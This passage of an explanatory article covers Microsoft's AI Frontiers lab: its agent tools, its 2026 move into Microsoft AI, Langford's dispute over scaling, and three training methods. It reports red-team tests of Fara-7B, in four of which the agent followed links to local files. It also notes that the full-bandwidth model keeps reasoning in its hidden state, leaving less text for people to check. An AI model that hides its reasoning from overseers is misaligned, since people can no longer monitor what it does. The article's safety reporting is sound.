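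The lab tried to make that oversight practical with Magentic-UI, an interface that let people follow and correct agents as they worked. A related interface, MagenticLite, records every action, lets the user stop the agent at any time and keeps its browser separate from the rest of the computer. The lab also tested Fara-7B in 13 hostile situations designed for Magentic-UI, including attempts to trick it into giving away information. Fara-7B avoided harm in nine. In the other four, it followed links to files on the computer, and the browser's own protections blocked them, so some of the protection came from outside the model, as with Magentic-One.

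Oversight is harder when agents deal with one another. In 2024 Kamar asked whether marketplaces of agents would emerge, and how agents could safely exchange information when they work for people who don't trust each other. The lab later released Magentic Marketplace, an open-source simulation for studying such markets before real money is involved.

### What outsiders could use

AutoGen had the clearest path to a product. Tech Brew reported that within about a year of AutoGen's release, Microsoft had turned it into a tool that let businesses build teams of agents with little programming. The lab also published Magentic-One's code and the trained Fara models, and the license for Fara-1.5 allows commercial use. Engineers working on Microsoft's Edge browser helped improve Fara-1.5, but that doesn't mean Edge uses it.

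The researchers were cautious about how people should use these systems. Magentic-One could take tens of minutes and several dollars to finish one task, and it did not retain what it learned for the next. Its most common fault was repeating actions that did not work. Microsoft released both generations of Fara as experimental previews, and the newer models still failed more often as tasks got longer. Fara-7B's developers advised users to watch it at all times, not to give it passwords, and to test it further before using it commercially.

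## The move into Microsoft AI and the dispute over scaling and research

In September 2026 Microsoft moved AI Frontiers out of Microsoft Research and into Microsoft AI. Two months later Langford announced that the lab had ended and that he had left. He blamed his new managers' faith in scaling, the practice of improving models mainly by adding computing power, data and parameters.

### The changes of 2026

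In March, Peter Lee handed MSR to Igor Tsyganskiy and became president of Microsoft Science, which covers physical, biological and medical research. GeekWire quoted Lee as saying he wanted fewer management duties and more time for technical work. Tsyganskiy remained Microsoft's chief information security officer, so the head of MSR again had a second large job. He called foundational research essential to the company's success and said it also had to have real-world impact.

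On 17 March Microsoft reorganized the division run by Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI. Jacob Andreou took over Copilot, the company's AI assistant, for consumers and businesses. This freed Suleyman to concentrate on building models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026). In *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Microsoft published the memos that Nadella and Suleyman had sent to employees that morning. Suleyman wrote that he would now put "all my energy" into superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and deliver "world class models" over the next five years.

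On 1 September, Turing, a company that sells training data to AI labs and helps businesses deploy agents, named Kamar its chief technology officer (Turing, 2026). According to Langford, Microsoft moved her old lab in early September, and the news appeared on Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* page on 14 September. Kamar may have left because she knew the move was coming, or Microsoft may have moved the lab because the lab had lost its leader. The dates fit both explanations, and neither Kamar nor Microsoft has publicly given one.

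Lee's departure from Microsoft became public two weeks later, on 1 October, when Stiffler (2026) reported it in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft's top science exec is leaving to fulfill a childhood dream* that Lee was going to advise the Mercedes Formula 1 team on AI. Nothing connects his departure with AI Frontiers, which he had stopped overseeing in March. Langford published "The End of AI Frontiers" on 6 November.

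### The case for the move

Microsoft wanted frontier models of its own. According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), Microsoft's earlier contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence but let it build smaller models. Suleyman announced a superintelligence team in November 2025. Days before the lab moved, Ali Farhadi, who leads that team, told Foley in *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) that its long-term mission was "self-sufficiency." By then Microsoft AI had built MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that uses 35 billion parameters at a time. Suleyman told eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO* that reasoning mattered more as models became agents that had to choose tools and make decisions over long tasks. AI Frontiers had spent three years on such agents, mostly with models from OpenAI and Alibaba, so the two groups seem to have had good reason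 to work together.

Microsoft AI also had far more computing power. Suleyman told his staff that the division's "long-term frontier scale compute roadmap" was settled. AI Frontiers had been short of computing power, as papers from Langford's side of the lab show. *Dion2* (2025), which presents a way to train models with less computation, describes its tests as preliminary and leaves large-scale experiments to future work. When the researchers tested the next version on a model with 14 billion parameters, they used only a tenth of the text they had used for a much smaller one, because of the computing power required.

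Scaling is also easier to plan. A company can train a series of small models, plot how their errors fall as computing power rises, and extend the curve to estimate what a much larger model will do before paying for it. An untested idea has no such curve. Langford concedes this, writing that bigger models do predict better and that, for a business, returns to scale are far more predictable than returns to research. He also accepted that merging two AI organizations could concentrate their efforts, and that each was ahead of the other in some areas.

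In March, Nadella had explained the Copilot changes by writing that "org boundaries will simply reflect system architecture and product shape". By the same principle, a lab that trains models belongs with the division that builds them. Microsoft Research called Microsoft AI "a natural fit" for the lab and promised that the lab would pursue the "same goal" there.

### Langford's account

Several of Microsoft AI's leaders came from Inflection, a startup that Suleyman co-founded. Langford described their core philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research". He wrote that the main work in such a place is getting, making and refining data, which was far from what his group did. He considered this misdirected and "not fun". He also wrote that there was plenty of evidence that Microsoft AI "just did not really want us", but he did not say what the evidence was.

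This account comes from one participant who had just left. No public reply from Microsoft has turned up, but some of the company's earlier statements and appointments don't fit his description well. In his March memo, Nadella listed "the next set of research breakthroughs" among the division's aims. Farhadi came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research organization he had led, and a GeekWire headline linked from Foley's interview reported that Microsoft had hired more former Ai2 researchers for his team. Still, this evidence doesn't disprove his account, since Microsoft could have left the research unfunded and assigned the researchers it hired to prepare data.

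Langford's description of the work also fits some parts of the lab better than others. A large part of AI Frontiers' work was making data, as with AgentInstruct and Fara, and those teams could have continued much the same work at Microsoft AI. The New York researchers, who were looking for new training methods and model designs, stood to lose more from the move. The September notice lists AgentInstruct, Phi, Fara, AutoGen and the Magentic systems among the lab's achievements, but none of the three New York projects that Langford singled out.

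Langford complained that the lab was "non-consensually reorged away". He considered returning to MSR but feared that its "basic deal", under which good work leads to good things, had broken down. He expected more such moves until MSR's leaders were willing to organize. He did not say who had decided on the transfer or whether anyone at MSR had opposed it.

Langford also wrote that every other member of the founding leadership team "seems to have come to a similar conclusion". He named nobody, and there is little public evidence for the claim. Sébastien Bubeck had gone to OpenAI in 2024, two years before the move. No public statement by Ahmed Awadallah about the transfer has turned up. Kamar did leave, but the reasons she gave in Turing's announcement were unrelated to scaling. She said AI research "doesn't happen in an isolated academic community anymore" and has to be close to real customers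 and to the people who build AI systems. She wanted to work between the frontier labs and businesses struggling to use their technology. Her reasoning is closer to Harry Shum's earlier argument for joining research to products than to Langford's complaint.

### Three ideas from New York

Langford's best evidence for the value of research is his own group's work. The earliest of the three projects, from November 2025, addresses a weakness in how language models learn. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so training does little to make it form a compact summary of what has happened. Similarly, someone following a chess game from a list of moves can reconstruct any position, but would find it easier to predict the next move from an up-to-date board.

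In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep something like the board. A model's hidden state is the set of numbers in its final layer after it reads a token. The researchers added a small network that predicts the next hidden state from the current one and the next token. The main model learns to produce hidden states that make this prediction easy while still predicting the next token itself. The researchers proved that if the model does both perfectly, each hidden state contains everything in the past that matters for predicting the future. This is because one can read the next token's probabilities off the state, use the small network to update the state, and repeat to the end of the text without looking back at earlier tokens.

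No real model meets that condition exactly, but the researchers report better planning and reasoning than with ordinary training, and up to 3.3 times faster text generation. Generation is faster because the small network drafts several tokens, which the full model then checks together.

*Dion3* (Amsel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concerns the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The makers of the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-5 have adopted an optimizer called Muon, which reaches a given quality in fewer steps than the older AdamW. It does this by evening out each adjustment so that a few strong directions don't dominate, but the computation this requires grows with the cube of a matrix's width. Dion3 evens out only some of the rows at each step, usually a quarter or an eighth, and accumulates changes to the others until those rows are selected. The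 researchers also rewrote the calculation and reduced communication between processors.

Together, the changes made Muon's step up to six times faster. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the step went from taking 26 times as long as AdamW's to four times as long. Models trained with Dion3 also predicted text slightly better than those trained with a tuned version of Muon, at every size from 3 to 14 billion parameters. But the optimizer step takes only 1% to 17% of total training time with Muon, so making it six times faster saves at most about 14% of that time, and less than 1% at the low end.

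Langford based his financial argument on the third idea, the full-bandwidth transformer. When a normal model writes, each token passes up through a stack of layers, and the model uses the top layer's hidden state to choose the next token. Only the chosen token returns to the bottom. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that token can carry about 17 bits of information, while the hidden state, which the model discards, is a long list of numbers.

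Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, fed that state back in along with the token. If *h* is the last hidden state and *e* is the list of numbers representing the new token, the next input is (*W*₁*h*) ⊙ σ(*W*₂*e*). Here *W*₁ and *W*₂ are learned matrices, σ turns every number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The token therefore controls how much of each part of the old state gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation needed to generate a token.

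Training is harder because each position now depends on the state from the position before it, whereas an ordinary transformer can train on every position of a text at once. The researchers approximated the feedback by running the model over the whole text, shifting its hidden states one place to the right, and running it again with those states as part of the input. They did this only in the last quarter of training to limit the extra computation. A model trained with only two passes became unstable when the feedback continued for longer than it had in training. Using three passes for 3% of the training batches fixed this.

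The largest runs used a model with 1 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens. After further training to follow instructions, the version with the most feedback passes compared with standard models as follows (the coding scores allow three attempts):

| Test | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 68.4% | 73.1% | 70.1% |
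| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 46.4% | 48.8% | 47.4% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 44.9% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Coding (MBPP) | 40.3% | 42.3% | 41.9% |

On three of the four tests, the full-bandwidth model matched or beat a model trained on two and a half times as much text. But because of the repeated passes, its main training took as much compute as training on 600 billion ordinary tokens, and it processed each prompt twice. A standard model trained on 600 billion tokens would be a fairer comparison, but the table doesn't include one. The researchers' summary more cautiously puts the benefit at roughly 1.5 times the training tokens.

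Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), an outside group, later tested the idea in *Attention Latent Feedback*. They found that feeding back only the top layer's state works less well than feeding back the state of a layer somewhat below it. Their design lets every layer read from the deeper layers of the previous position, and it beat the full-bandwidth transformer at all three sizes tested, up to 4 billion parameters. At the smallest size, using it was equivalent to training on 1.38 times as many tokens. The results support Langford's view that the approach is promising, though they also show how quickly others can improve on a published idea.

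### What would it be worth to halve the cost?

Langford wrote that experiments at ByteDance suggest that a variant of the full-bandwidth transformer may match a model twice its size. He invited readers to "do the math" on halving the cost of training and inference (running a trained model) in an industry investing nearly a trillion dollars.

The claim about inference follows if the ByteDance result holds. The computation needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a model half the size needs about half as much. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so halving the parameters should halve that too, but the feedback passes add some back. On the schedules that Wang and colleagues used for their largest runs, training takes 1.28 to 1.5 times as much computation as usual. Training a half-size model would therefore take 64%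 to 75% of the original computation, a saving of 25% to 36%.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model and $1 billion running it. If the ByteDance result carries over to its model, the total bill falls from $2 billion to between $1.14 billion and $1.25 billion, a saving of about 38% to 43%.

Wang and colleagues' summary figure implies a much smaller saving. They measured the benefit in training tokens, and a model that has learned more from the same text is no cheaper to run per token. To match a standard model trained on 600 billion tokens, theirs would use the equivalent of 512 to 600 billion. The company in the example would save at most $150 million on training and nothing on inference, unless the model also needed fewer tokens to reach an answer. In some of their comparisons, their model matched models trained on twice the tokens, which would raise the training saving to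 between 25% and 36%. By the same calculation, Xiong and colleagues' design saves about a tenth of training costs at their smallest model size.

Langford's trillion also includes buildings, power and chips that companies have already paid for, and some of those chips do other work. More importantly, Wang and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues tested this kind of feedback only on models of 4 billion parameters or fewer, which are far smaller than the models where the savings would be largest.

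His argument would still hold without the full halving, however. One percent of a trillion dollars is $10 billion, and a lab of 50 people costs a small fraction of that. A doubling of efficiency also has a precedent. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites evidence that Muon was twice as computationally efficient as AdamW in language model training. Suleyman's memo included the goal of serving AI more cheaply at "immense scale". Langford was therefore offering something the division wanted, and each percentage point saved would be worth more as its spending on scaling grew.

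The weak point in the case for research is that Microsoft's competitors can share the savings. Muon came from outside Microsoft, and any company can use it. Langford's group published its methods with code, so ByteDance or OpenAI could use them just as easily. A company might reasonably let others invent and then copy what works, but it would still need people who can tell which of many published ideas will work in its own models, and researchers who have built such methods are well placed to do that. On the evidence so far, research has returned enough to justify pursuing it alongside scaling. That evidence doesn't show that these three ideas were a better use of the money than a bigger model would have been.

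### Getting ideas into products

Langford's second reason for leaving was that he could not get innovation used, "or even seriously considered", at Microsoft AI. He expected his chances from MSR to be worse. His experience counts against Shum's theory that closeness to products gives research its influence, because his formal position was as close as possible to Microsoft's model builders.

However, he had been there for two months at most, which is very little time to change how a large division trains its models. The full-bandwidth transformer would also have been hard to adopt. Companies improve reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which often requires calculating how likely a model was to write a given answer. An ordinary transformer can do this for the whole answer at once, but a full-bandwidth one has to replay the answer token by token to recover its hidden states. Wang and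 colleagues suggested ways around this but described them as hypothetical and untested. The makers of MAI-Thinking-1 could have had a good technical reason to wait, whatever they thought of research.

AutoGen became a Microsoft business tool while AI Frontiers was still part of MSR, so an idea could reach a product from a separate organization. But tools like AutoGen that run on top of a model are easier to adopt, because a product team can try them without retraining anything. A new architecture or optimizer needs the consent of whoever controls the next big training run. Being in the same division as those people probably helps, but only if the division's leaders are willing to use part of the run for an experiment.

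Researchers also take ideas with them when they leave. Kwangjun Ahn, who worked on Dion3 at Microsoft, had joined the chipmaker NVIDIA by the time the paper came out. The two lead researchers on the full-bandwidth transformer were interns from Johns Hopkins and Princeton. Langford wrote that the remaining group would offer no internships in the coming year.

### Publication and safety

After the move, Microsoft Research still described the lab as one that champions openness "by publishing our research and contributing to open source". This was part of the lab's general description, and the transfer notice above it made no new promise to publish. All three New York papers came out before September. A division that wants to be self-sufficient has a commercial reason to keep its best methods private, but publishing can help it recruit researchers.

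The prospects for agent safety look better, at least judging by Microsoft's public commitments. Suleyman defines humanist superintelligence as advanced AI that remains "controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, he told Albergotti (2025) that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission", and Albergotti reported that the team would put human control ahead of maximum capability. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), Suleyman promised to stop developing any system with "the potential to run away from us". These commitments are stronger than the lab's last mission statement, which mentioned neither safety nor control.

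They are also general, while the lab's safety work consisted of specific tasks, such as red teaming agents and testing whether the agents stopped at critical points. Neither Suleyman's statements nor the September notice commits anyone to continuing this work, and Langford doesn't discuss it in his post.

One of Langford's favored ideas could make oversight harder. Before instruction training, the full-bandwidth model often wrote shorter reasoning. Wang and colleagues think this is because it kept intermediate results in its hidden state. Shorter reasoning takes less compute but leaves less text for a person to check. The effect was weaker after instruction training, and they suggested further training that might preserve it.
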